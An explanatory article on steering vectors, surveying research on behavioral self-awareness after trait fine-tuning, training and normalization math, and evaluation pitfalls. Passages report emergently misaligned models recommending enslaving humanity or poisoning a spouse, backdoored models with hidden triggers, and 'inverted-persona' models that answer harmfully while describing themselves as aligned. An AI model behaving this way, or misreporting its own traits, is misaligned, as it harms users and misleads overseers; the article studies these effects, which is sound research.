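# Replacing trait fine-tuning with one trained steering vector: behavior, self-description and parameter count

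## Traits learned from examples, and the idea of replacing them with one vector

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, then often fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller dataset to give it a particular skill or manner. In trait fine-tuning, the examples show a behavior without naming it. They might be a few hundred gambles, each with the riskier option as the right answer, that never include the word "risky".

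In January 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported in *Tell me about yourself* that models with this kind of training can also describe the trait when asked. Other researchers then tried to find out how little of a model has to change for this to happen. They froze every weight and trained a single vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal state at one layer while it runs. A vector that reproduces both the behavior and the description could replace the whole fine-tune, and its few thousand numbers would be far easier to study than changes to billions of weights.

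### Where a vector enters the model

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of several dozen layers. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP block works on each position separately: it expands the vector into a larger set of intermediate values, transforms those, and compresses them back to the width of the stream. The matrix that does the compressing is the down-projection. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and writing $h$ for the stream at one position, a layer does this:

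$$h \leftarrow h + \text{Attention}(h, \text{earlier positions}), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \text{MLP}(h)$$

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. Layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so what one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it.

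Changing all the weights of a large model is expensive, so researchers often fine-tune with a LoRA adapter, a small trainable matrix that they add to a frozen one. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, give the standard formula:

$$h = \left(W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\right)x$$

Here $x$ is the input to the matrix and $h$ now stands for its output. $W$ is the frozen matrix, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. $B$ has size $d \times r$ and $A$ has size $r \times k$, where $r$ is the rank. $\alpha$ sets the strength. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together have $r(d+k)$ numbers, compared with $dk$ in $W$. For a $4{,}000 \times 4{,}000$ matrix and rank 1, that is 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

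The rank-1 case is worth a closer look, because it is almost a steering vector already. When $r = 1$, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, so $BAx$ is just $B$ multiplied by the number $Ax$. Whatever the input, the adapter writes along the same direction, and the input decides only how much it writes and with which sign. A steering vector drops even that dependence:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + c\,v$$

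The vector $v$ and the strength $c$ stay the same for every prompt. Researchers get $v$ in two ways. An extracted vector comes from subtraction, for example a fine-tuned model's average activations (the values inside a running model) minus those of the original model. A trained vector comes from gradient descent, which adjusts $v$ little by little, with all weights frozen, until the model gives the answers in the training examples.

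Steering adds a constant vector to a model's activations. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) sets out the working assumption behind this method, which is that models represent many high-level concepts as directions in their activations. Adding a concept's direction strengthens the concept in the output, and subtracting it suppresses the concept. Steering is also useful for comparing what a model says with what it does because, as Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, the same vector is added whether the model is filling in a questionnaire or performing a task.

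### Models that describe a trait they learned from examples

The simplest of the Betley experiments concerned risk. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reproduces one training item, which asks the model to choose between posting a meme that will certainly get 100 likes and one that will get either 1,000 or none. The model must answer with a single letter. The dataset has 288 such questions, and the risky option is sometimes A and sometimes B, so the model cannot match the training answers by always picking the same letter. In some items the two options are worth the same on average. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) gives the example of a 50% chance of $100 against a guaranteed $50, where only a preference for risk favors the gamble.

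After this training, the researchers asked the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, about itself. It described its approach to decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although words like "risk" had not appeared in the training data. In some questions, the researchers asked directly whether it preferred risk or safety. In others, they asked it to rate itself from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking), or told it that it had been fine-tuned on lotteries and asked it to guess whether the training favored risk or safety.

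Cocola (2025) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and sampled 100 answers per model. When asked to describe its own attitude in one word, the risk-seeking model most often answered "bold". The effect was weaker on a second dataset of bare lotteries with random probabilities and payoffs. Models learned the preference there too, but their most common answer was "optimistic" whichever preference they had learned. So a model can learn a behavior from examples without learning to describe it clearly, and the form of the examples seems to matter.

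The code experiment followed the same plan. Betley and colleagues collected 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the text didn't mention. Quanta Magazine reports that the resulting model rated the security of its own code at 15 on a scale of 1 to 100. They also trained models to play Make Me Say, a word game in which the player tries to get its partner to say a secret word, such as "ring", without using the word itself. They tested self-description by checking whether the model could identify its secret word, for instance by picking it from a list of ten.

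Backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only when a particular trigger is in the prompt, were a harder test. In this experiment the model took risks when the trigger was present and otherwise behaved like the original, and it could report to some extent that it had a backdoor. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that the models failed to name the trigger unless the training data also included reversed examples, which run from the response back to the prompt. Even the finding that models can report having a backdoor has proved fragile. In the interim report's replication on Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model from Google, the original model reported a backdoor as often as the backdoored ones did.

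Researchers call this kind of accurate self-description behavioral self-awareness. The term refers to the accuracy of the answers and implies nothing about consciousness. Behavioral self-awareness is one case of out-of-context reasoning, which *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a model using its fine-tuning documents to inform its answer to a prompt unlike any of them.

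When the researchers asked the insecure-code model to rate its own alignment (roughly, how well it accords with human values), it answered 40 out of 100, which led them to test it on questions unrelated to code. Some of its answers recommended enslaving humanity or poisoning a husband. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues published this in February 2025 as *Emergent Misalignment*, and the title has become the term for broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned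 only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

Misaligned models often describe themselves accurately too. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers or insecure code, then trained them again on correct data. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means fully misaligned, the models' average self-rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the first round of training and fell to 0.19 after the second. Across 15 models, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. Self-ratings were less accurate in the two smaller sizes, where they fell after the second round but understated how harmful the models' answers still were.

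In other cases, fine-tuned models fail to describe the behavior they learned. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) covers six harmful fine-tunes of Qwen 2.5 32B. Some of the resulting models picked the description of a misaligned AI as their own, but others, which the paper labels "inverted-persona" models, gave harmful answers and still picked the description of an aligned AI. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning a model to leave certain ingredients out of its dishes raised compliance from 4% to 90%, yet the model's score for stating the constraint fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Since a model can learn a behavior without becoming able to report it, cases where fine-tuning produces both need an explanation.

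### What the vector has to match

Testing a substitute takes three versions of the same model: the original, the fine-tune, and the original with the vector added. It isn't enough for the vector to beat the original. If $S$ is a score on some test, the share of the fine-tune's effect that the vector recovers is

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{vector}} - S_{\text{original}}}{S_{\text{fine-tune}} - S_{\text{original}}}$$

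For example, Vaugrante and colleagues report self-ratings of 0.04 and 0.53, so a vector that brought the original model to about 0.29 would have recovered half of the fine-tune's effect. The ratio is meaningless when the fine-tune shows no effect, which is the problem with backdoor self-report on Gemma. If the fine-tuned model can't report its backdoor, we learn nothing about vectors when a vector also fails to make the model report it.

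The easiest test uses questions from the training task that the model has not seen. A vector could pass it by exploiting a superficial pattern in the wording. In the meme question and another item that Cocola quotes, the safe option includes the word "definitely". A model that had only learned to avoid that word would look like a risk-taker on every item with the same wording.

Tests on new tasks guard against this, and results from Kocielnik and colleagues suggest the worry is serious. They extracted vectors for risk-taking in nine ways and tested them on four open models with two games. In one game the model decides how many cards to turn over, at the risk of hitting a losing card, and in the other it decides how far to pump a balloon that may burst. Vectors extracted from the model's own decisions in one game had large effects on that game but kept only 7% of their effect on the other.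 Vectors extracted from explicit instructions to take or avoid risk worked more broadly, but lost about two thirds of their behavioral effect once the researchers removed surface cues, such as a tendency to choose larger quantities.

Self-description and behavior need separate tests, because steering can easily change one with little or no effect on the other. Kocielnik and colleagues built vectors from descriptions of a risk-taking or outgoing personality. These shifted questionnaire answers beyond the range of random vectors in 31 of 40 comparisons, but shifted behavior in games beyond that range in none of 40. Vectors built from the model's own choices had a clear effect on behavior in all 16 comparisons, but a weak, inconsistent one on the questionnaires. None of these vectors came from a trait fine-tune or from gradient descent, so the results are not evidence against trained vectors.

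The remaining requirement is that the model stays coherent. Any vector will make a model's output incoherent if it is applied strongly enough, and some incoherent answers can be mistaken for the trait. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI steered GPT-4o toward misalignment, they capped the strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. Researchers usually measure coherence separately, by having another language model, called a judge, score the answers. This score matters most when the main measurement can't detect incoherence. For instance, the interim report measures self-description by a logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for a risky answer word and a safe one, which can be computed even if the model would write gibberish when answering freely.

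Coherence can also fail in a way specific to self-description. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained adapters to push a model's activations toward the direction of a hidden behavior while the model answered questions about itself. If the behavior was switching to French, this push alone could make the model answer in French instead of saying that it switches to French. They had to add a second term to the training objective to keep the answers in ordinary English.

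### What a full substitute would imply

A constant vector can only shift the state that the frozen weights process, and the shift is the same for every prompt. It therefore cannot store the training examples and look up the right one. If the shifted model picks gambles, rates itself 90 out of 100 for risk and calls itself bold, then the mechanism that turns the shift into those different outputs was in the model before the vector was trained.

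Wang, Engels and colleagues propose an explanation along these lines, which they call a "fuzzy hypothesis". They suggest that the original model already represents the concept and that various circuits already use that representation. Fine-tuning finds the direction that represents the concept and pushes activations along it, which affects every circuit that uses it, including those that produce answers about the model itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and takes the steering-vector result for risk as a sign that self-description comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism that gives the model access to its own internal states.

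Separate evidence indicates that the trait behind emergent misalignment is present before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant directions before any misaligned fine-tune exists, so they can't be a by-product of the fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues steered ordinary aligned models with single features of this kind and got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents from a pre-training corpus for text that matched the features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

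When one vector changes both what a model does and what it says about itself, though, the two changes may not share a cause, because the vector could be the sum of two unrelated ones. Kocielnik and colleagues added a vector that changed only behavior to one that changed only self-report, and the sum changed both. When they flipped the sign of one of the two, reported risk and actual risk moved in opposite directions in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model.

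Kocielnik and colleagues deliberately included both behavior and self-description. Trained vectors are more interesting because a vector trained on gambles learns only from choices between A and B, without any questions about the model, so training does not directly reward a separate component for self-description. If the model still describes itself accurately, both outputs may depend on the same internal representation. Another, less interesting possibility is that pushing the model toward gambles also makes words like "bold" more likely, whoever the question is about.

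## How to train one additive vector at one layer

A trained vector $v$ has one number for each dimension of the residual stream. Each training step runs some examples through the frozen model with $v$ added at one chosen place, measures the probability of the wanted answers, and adjusts $v$ to raise it. The gradient still has to pass back through every layer above the vector, which adds compute to each step.

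Wang and colleagues, who proposed the fuzzy hypothesis, trained vectors in Gemma 3 12B this way on the gambles. Other researchers chose differently for most of the settings, so the recipe is a good guide to the decisions involved.

### Layer, site and token positions

Nobody has a reliable rule for choosing the layer in advance, so researchers usually train a separate vector or adapter at each candidate layer and compare the results. Wang and colleagues chose layer 22 of 48 for the gambles. In the same model, the best layer was 2 for a numerical function that the model had to infer from inputs and outputs, and 15 for a city hidden behind a codename. With rank-1 adapters, Bozoukov and colleagues got their best results at layer 19 for gambles in one model and layer 6 for insecure code in another.

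Vectors trained at different layers can work equally well but in different ways. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained one vector at a time at different layers of two models, rewarding correct answers to math problems. Vectors at most layers improved performance. But as the effect of an early vector passed through the model, its direction drifted until it was nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. Two layers of one model also did worse than their neighbors because of a normalization step later in the model, so trying only one layer risks picking a bad one.

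Within the layer, the vector can be added to the residual stream or to the MLP block's output. Wang and colleagues chose the MLP output. According to the interim report, an earlier account of the same project, the residual stream had a norm (length) above 3,000, and training seemed more stable on the smaller MLP output. This makes sense because the usual optimizer changes each number in the vector by an amount that depends mostly on the learning rate. A vector that starts with norm 1 would therefore need many steps to have much effect on a state of norm 3,000.

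A vector can be trained in the residual stream if it is scaled up during training. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, did this in the same 12B model, also at layer 22. At each step they multiplied the vector by a strength drawn at random from a list running from 20 to 200. The trained vectors typically had norms of 20 to 30, so their scaled norms ranged from several hundred to several thousand, about the size of the residual stream's. Results varied less between training runs with this random scaling than without it.

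The last choice about where to add the vector is the token position. For the gambles, Wang and colleagues added it only at the last token before the answer. Every earlier position then runs exactly as it does in the original model, so the vector can change only how the last position uses the information from earlier ones. For the hidden city, they added it only at the codename.

Adding the vector at one token position is enough when the answer is one letter. For longer answers, researchers usually add it at every generated token, and sometimes at every prompt token too, but this can make the answer worse. In one of the models that Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues studied, the vector at the last layer mainly made the answer more likely to begin with "Step". When the model always picked its most likely token, putting that word at the end of the prompt worked better than the vector. They suggest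 that the vector helped at the first token but interfered with all the others.

### The loss, its gradient and the training run

The loss is the negative log-probability of the wanted answers. For $N$ examples, where $x_i$ is a prompt and $y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,T_i}$ are the tokens of the wanted answer,

$$L(v) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t};\, v\right)$$

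The model predicts each answer token given the correct earlier tokens, whether or not it would have generated them. For a gamble, the inner sum has a single term, the log-probability of the correct letter.

To get the gradient for a single-token answer, write $a$ for the activation after the vector is in place, $z$ for the logits and $p$ for the probabilities. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $z$ with respect to $a$, and let $e_y$ be a vector with a 1 at the wanted token and 0 everywhere else. Then

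$$\nabla_v \ell = J^\top (p - e_y)$$

The term in parentheses is the error in the model's prediction. $J^\top$ carries that error back through the later layers to the place where the vector enters. If the vector enters at several positions, their contributions add up. When nearly all the probability is on A and B, the formula reduces to

$$\nabla_v \ell = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_a\left(z_y - z_{\text{other}}\right)$$

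Gradient descent therefore moves $v$ in the direction that widens the wanted letter's lead. It weights each question by the probability the model still gives the wrong letter, so a question the model gets right with probability 0.99 has one fiftieth the weight of one it gets right with probability 0.5. Averaging over a batch tends to cancel directions that help on some questions and hurt on others, leaving those that help on most questions. This is the reason to expect a vector trained on many different gambles to capture something they have in common.

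Wang and colleagues start from a random vector of norm 1. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues start from zero, so that training begins with exactly the original model. Both methods work. A vector can start at zero, unlike the two matrices of a LoRA adapter, which can't both start there because each one's gradient contains the other as a factor. The advantage of a random start is that different seeds begin in different places. Wang and colleagues ran five seeds, which gives some idea of how much the result depends on chance.

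They trained the vector with an 8-bit version of Adam, which saves memory. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and its square for each trained number, and uses them to even out the size of the steps. These averages are based on very few gradients at first, so it's common to raise the learning rate gradually, which they did over 20 warm-up steps. They didn't use weight decay, which is commonly added to pull trained numbers toward zero, and nothing in the loss limits the vector's length. If a longer vector makes the right letters slightly more probable, training will keep lengthening it.

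In this recipe, gradient descent sets both the vector's length and its direction, so there is no separate strength to choose. Anyone who varies the strength afterwards should choose it using different data from the final test. Wu and colleagues took ten instructions for each concept, picked the best strength on five and reported the score on the other five.

### A vector as a bias, and what normalization does to it

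The last step of an MLP block multiplies its intermediate values $u$ by the down-projection. Some models then add a fixed vector $b$, called a bias. With a steering vector at the MLP output, this becomes

$$W_{\text{down}}\,u + b + v = W_{\text{down}}\,u + (b + v)$$

Training $v$ is therefore the same as training the bias and freezing everything else. If the model has no bias there, $v$ becomes one. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to describe weight fine-tuning, LoRA and steering with one formula. Weight fine-tuning can change both the matrix and the bias, LoRA changes the matrix, and steering changes only the bias. BitFit, a 2021 method that fine-tunes only a model's bias terms, is a precedent, as *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) points out. A good argument for working with biases, from *Label-free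 steering* (2026), is that they are the smallest possible change to a layer that still has a direct interpretation. A bias shifts the layer's output by the same vector whatever the input.

The vector for the gambles acts as a bias only at the last token position, whereas a real bias acts at every position.

Gemma 3 adds a more serious complication. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists normalization both before and after the main parts of a layer, and Google's *Source code for maxtext.models.gemma3* shows the order of operations: the layer computes the MLP output, normalizes it, and only then adds it to the residual stream. Gemma 2 has this second normalization as well, while the first Gemma does not, according to *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026). Wang and colleagues add their vector before it. The normalization is a function called RMSNorm.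 For an MLP output $m$ of width $d$, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$\text{RMSNorm}(m) = \gamma \odot \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert m \rVert}\, m$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned scale for each coordinate and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Apart from $\gamma$, the result always has norm $\sqrt{d}$, and as *GeoNorm* (2026) notes, multiplying the input by a positive number changes nothing. So the amount of $v$ that gets through depends on what the MLP block was about to write.

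For example, suppose $d = 4$, so $\sqrt{d} = 2$. Let every entry of $\gamma$ be 1 and the last two coordinates always be zero. The steering vector is $(0, 3)$ in the first two coordinates.

| MLP output | Normalized, without the vector | Normalized, with the vector | Change in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.6, 1.2) | (−0.4, 1.2) |
| (40, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.99, 0.15) | (−0.01, 0.15) |
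| (0, 4) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| (0, −2) | (0, −2) | (0, 2) | (0, 4) |

The same vector has a moderate effect in the first row, almost none when the MLP output is ten times larger, and none at all when the output already points the same way. In the last row it reverses what the block writes. In general the change is

$$\gamma \odot \sqrt{d}\left[\frac{v}{\lVert m+v\rVert} + \left(\frac{1}{\lVert m+v\rVert}-\frac{1}{\lVert m\rVert}\right)m\right]$$

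The first term always points along $\gamma \odot v$, but its size varies with the input. The second rescales the MLP block's original output. So in Gemma 3, a trained vector can exactly replace a bias in the down-projection, but not a constant shift of the residual stream. It is somewhat closer to a rank-1 adapter, which also writes along one direction by varying amounts. It still can't store answers to particular questions, because $v$ itself adds only that one direction.

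Normalization also limits how much the vector can add to the residual stream. As $v$ gets longer, the normalized output approaches $\gamma \odot \sqrt{d}\,v/\lVert v\rVert$ for every prompt, so a very long vector erases what the MLP block would have contributed at that position.

The gradient changes too. Wu and colleagues compare a vector in the residual stream, which receives the gradient $g$ that arrives there, with a bias inside a block. The bias receives $J_f^\top g$, where $J_f$ contains the derivatives of whatever follows the bias inside the block. (Their formula has the frozen weight matrix as an additional factor, which the chain rule does not produce for a bias added after that matrix.) For RMSNorm this works out to

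$$\nabla_v L = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert a\rVert}\left(I - \frac{aa^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\right)(\gamma \odot g), \qquad a = m + v$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The gradient has no component along $a$ itself, and it shrinks as $a$ grows. Two researchers who train "a vector at layer 22", one at the MLP output and one in the residual stream, are therefore solving different optimization problems and shouldn't expect to find the same vector.

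### Why later layers have to do the work

Because the letter of the risky option varies between gambles, a vector can only succeed with the help of later layers. To see why, suppose that A and B are risky equally often and the vector goes in after the last layer, where only the final matrix remains. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the rows of that matrix for the two letters. Adding $v$ to the state $h$ changes the gap between their logits to

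$$(u_A - u_B)\cdot h + (u_A - u_B)\cdot v$$

The second term, $\delta$, is the same for every question. A positive $\delta$ favors A and a negative one favors B, regardless of which letter is risky. Most models normalize the state before the final matrix, but if the scale is the same for every prompt, this only divides the gap by a positive number and doesn't change which letter is ahead. The learned scale can be folded into the final matrix.

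In an example with four questions, the original model always chooses the safe answer. A is risky on two of them, with gaps of −2 and −1, so the model picks B. B is risky on the other two, with gaps of 1 and 2, so the model picks A. With $\delta = 3$, all four gaps are positive and the model always picks A, which is risky on two of the four questions. With $\delta = 1.5$, the gaps are −0.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and only one answer is risky. No value of $\delta$ produces more than two risky answers.

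The same holds for any number of questions. Let $F_A$ be the share of questions with a gap below $-\delta$ among those where A is risky, and $F_B$ the same share among those where B is risky. The model then makes the risky choice with frequency

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(F_B - F_A\right)$$

If the original model has no preference about risk, the two shares are equal and the result is 50%. If it prefers safety, gaps tend to be lower when A is risky, so $F_A$ is at least as large as $F_B$ and the result is at most 50%. The result can exceed 50% only if the original model already leans toward risk, and the excess then comes from that existing preference. Training also gets little signal, because the gradient from each question points along $u_A - u_B$ or exactly against it, and the two groups largely cancel.

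When a vector at layer 22 produces risky choices on new questions with both labelings, the layers above must have combined it with information about which option is risky. The vector could change what information attention at the last position takes from the question, or an MLP block could respond to the vector and the content of the options together. The training data doesn't determine which of these happens.

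Results from other tasks are consistent with this. When Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues trained a vector at the last layer of a math model, its largest effect was to make answers begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt without the vector gave about 75% of the vector's improvement. A vector trained one layer earlier improved accuracy more, and it worked mostly through the one MLP block still above it. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) covers an even simpler method, adding fixed numbers to the logits. This could change formatting and when the model stopped writing, but could not adapt reasoning to the context.

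On math, the last-layer vector closed more than half of the gap between the original model and full training, but a high math score can be misleading. A vector can score well just by making a few tokens more likely if the same tokens help on every question. The gambles are a better test because no single token helps on all of them.

### Vectors computed from activations

An extracted vector needs no loss function. The most common method takes pairs of texts that do and don't show a behavior, and averages the differences between their activations:

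$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\right]$$

Wang and colleagues extracted their steering vectors from single-layer LoRA adapters. They recorded what the adapter added to the MLP output at the last 20 tokens of a passage, skipping the earliest tokens because the differences there sometimes spiked. The difference vectors $\Delta_j$ pointed along nearly the same line, even for a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, which suggests the adapter had learned something close to a steering vector.

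They then reduced the differences to one vector in two ways. One was to scale each difference to norm 1 and average them. The other was to take the first principal component, the direction along which the differences extend furthest:

$$w = \arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert = 1}\sum_j (w \cdot \Delta_j)^2$$

Standard software subtracts the average difference before computing the principal component. Subtracting it would remove the signal if all the differences were identical, but does little harm if they point the same way and differ in length. A principal component also has an arbitrary sign and no natural size. Wang and colleagues set the sign and size by projecting the adapter's output onto the unit vector and averaging over the 20 tokens. Bozoukov and colleagues also use the principal component and adjust its strength with a multiplier.

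Training tends to give more effective vectors. Wu and colleagues compared ways to make Gemma 2 9B write about a given concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, a trained vector at layer 20 scored 0.788, a mean-difference vector scored 0.322, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.075. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for two fine-tuned image-generation models, where cutting the models' own adapters down to rank 1 kept only 43% and 63% of the improvement, less than steering vectors recovered.

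Extracted vectors are better evidence about the fine-tune, though. If a vector taken from the fine-tuned model reproduces its behavior, the fine-tune contained a direction that can produce that behavior. A trained vector that succeeds shows only that some direction is sufficient, and the fine-tune may have worked differently. In the interim report, the trained vector for safe choices had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 (an angle of about 60 degrees) with the one extracted from the adapter, though this is far more than two random directions would have in a space this large. The extracted vector was also close to words such as "cautious", while the words closest to the trained vector were mostly meaningless.

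For the numerical functions, Wang and colleagues found low cosine similarity between vectors trained on the same task with different seeds. The interim report suggests that many directions may have equivalent effects. There must be limits to this, because when Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues trained two new vectors that had to be perpendicular to successful ones, neither performed as well as the originals. It would still be a mistake to treat the direction of one trained vector as the only direction for a trait.

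The vector can also be trained on a single example instead of an average over many. Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan introduced this method in February 2025, in *One-Shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-Relevant Behaviors in LLMs*. The loss is the one above with $N = 1$, and Bozoukov and colleagues took their training objective from this work. Training on one example is useful when examples are scarce or when the goal is to find out how little data is enough. But training on one gamble with B as the risky option can't separate a preference for risk from a preference for the letter B. The experiment would need at least a second copy of the question with the options swapped.

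### What goes wrong, and how it shows

To see when a vector becomes too strong, Xu and colleagues tracked the probabilities of two answers, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. As strength increased, the log of the ratio between these probabilities rose steadily and then leveled off. They also tracked a measure based on the sum of the two probabilities, which falls when the model stops giving either answer. This measure was highest near zero strength and declined as strength moved away from zero in either direction.

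The same check works for gambles. Suppose the original model gives the risky letter a probability of 0.6 and the safe one 0.3, and a strong vector changes these to 0.02 and 0.001. The logit difference rises from 0.7 to 3.0, a large apparent improvement, but the combined probability of the two letters falls from 90% to about 2%. Any result reported only as logit differences should also include this combined probability.

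A vector can overfit to the training format, and held-out questions in that format won't reveal it. One sign of overfitting is a large drop in performance when the same choice appears with different labels or in a free-form answer. Another is that starting the answer with a fixed word gives most of the vector's benefit, as "To" did in the math experiment.

Choosing the layer on test data inflates the result. Suppose 48 vectors, one for each layer, all perform at chance on a test of ten two-way questions. If their results were independent, the best vector would get at least eight questions right with a probability of 93%. Neighboring layers behave alike, so the real inflation is smaller, but it doesn't disappear. Wang and colleagues identified their best layers from curves of test performance, and Bozoukov and colleagues report the best layer for each task without naming the data they used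 to choose it. This probably matters little for the gambles, since adapters at many neighboring layers worked about equally well. It matters more for the hidden city, where only layers 14 to 16 gave notable results. Choosing the layer on a separate set of questions avoids the problem. That set should include questions about the model itself if the test measures self-description.

The remaining fault, instability across inputs, affects steering vectors in general. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested mean-difference vectors on 36 sets of two-way questions about a model's behavior and personality. The effects varied a lot between behaviors and between individual questions. Vectors were more reliable when the underlying activation differences pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behavior were well separated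 along the vector. The gambling adapter looks promising by the first measure because its activation differences are closely aligned. But Braun's result may not apply to it, because Braun compared pairs of prompts in one model, while Wang and colleagues compared two models on the same prompt.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, look for the cause in the curvature of the loss. They start from earlier findings that a mean-difference vector pushes behavior the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs. Then they compute how quickly the gradient changes as the vector changes. The main part of this matrix of second derivatives, at strength 1, is

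$$H \approx \mathbb{E}_x\left[J^\top\left(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)J\right]$$

Its largest eigenvalues belong to "sharp" directions, in which a tiny change to the vector changes the logits a lot. Azizi and colleagues report that this effect varies erratically between inputs. Sharp directions made up only 1–5% of the squared norm of their vectors. Yet when they steered with this part alone, the unwanted token ranked above the wanted one on 53–100% of inputs, in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer. Removing this part barely changed the vector's direction and improved open-ended answers in all 25 conditions they tested.

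The claim that sharp directions reverse behavior needs some caution. The paper's measure counts an input as a reversal whenever the unwanted token is more probable than the wanted one under steering, so it would include inputs where the original model already preferred the unwanted token. The improvement in open-ended answers is better evidence because it compares two versions of the same vector directly.

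Neither study used vectors trained on a trait, and it's unclear whether training makes the problem better or worse. The gradient $J^\top(p - e_y)$ is largest in the directions to which the logits respond most, so gradient descent tends to move along sharp directions early on. Averaging over many questions should cancel the parts that help on one question and hurt on another, but with about 230 training questions the cancellation may be far from complete. A direct check is to look at each test question separately, as the interim report did for its ten self-description questions, because an average could easily hide two or three that moved the wrong way.

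## Risk-seeking: comparing the vector with the fine-tune on choices and self-description

Researchers have compared a vector with a fine-tune most thoroughly for risk-seeking. Most of the evidence comes from the interim report and a paper that Wang and colleagues presented in July 2025 at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. Both describe the same project and model, Gemma 3 12B, so the paper extends the interim report but doesn't independently confirm it.

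### Two fine-tunes with opposite answers

The training data are the set of 288 two-option questions that includes the choice between two memes. The researchers randomly assigned 80% of the questions (about 230) to training and kept the other 20% (about 58) for validation. They made two fine-tunes from the same questions, one trained to answer with the letter of the risky option and the other with the letter of the safe option.

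Training in both directions is a useful control. The two sets of correct answers are exact opposites, so if the original model always answers A or B, its accuracies on the two sets must add up to 100%, and it can't start above 50% on both. A change that merely damaged the model would tend to shift both versions' self-descriptions the same way, while a learned preference should make them diverge.

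According to the interim report, a rank-4 LoRA adapter on all layers gave the right letter on 56 of the 58 validation questions, or about 97%. An adapter on a single layer did as well if the layer was between about 18 and 28. With so few questions, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 99%, so the scores are far above chance but too imprecise to show which of these adapters is best.

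Adapters at the last layers presumably fail because too few layers remain above them to compute the right letter. It is harder to explain why adapters at the earliest layers fail, since nearly the whole model could still use what an adapter adds at layer 5. Perhaps the model hasn't yet computed which option is risky, or perhaps the adapter's contribution changes too much as it passes through the later layers. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

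For self-description, the researchers wrote ten questions modeled on Betley's, set up so that the next token would be either a risky or a safe answer, and measured the gap between the two logits. A gap of 2 means the model gives the risky answer about seven times the probability of the safe one. The gap can show a shift even when the most likely answer stays the same. Unlike Betley and colleagues, the researchers did not ask each question in several paraphrases, so an odd wording could affect the interim report's result more.

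The researchers also gave the model these questions as plain text, without the formatting that marks a message from a user to an assistant. Betley and colleagues had done the same. With the chat formatting, the model tends to reply that it is a language model with no personality. Plain text avoids this but makes it less certain that the model takes "you" to mean itself.

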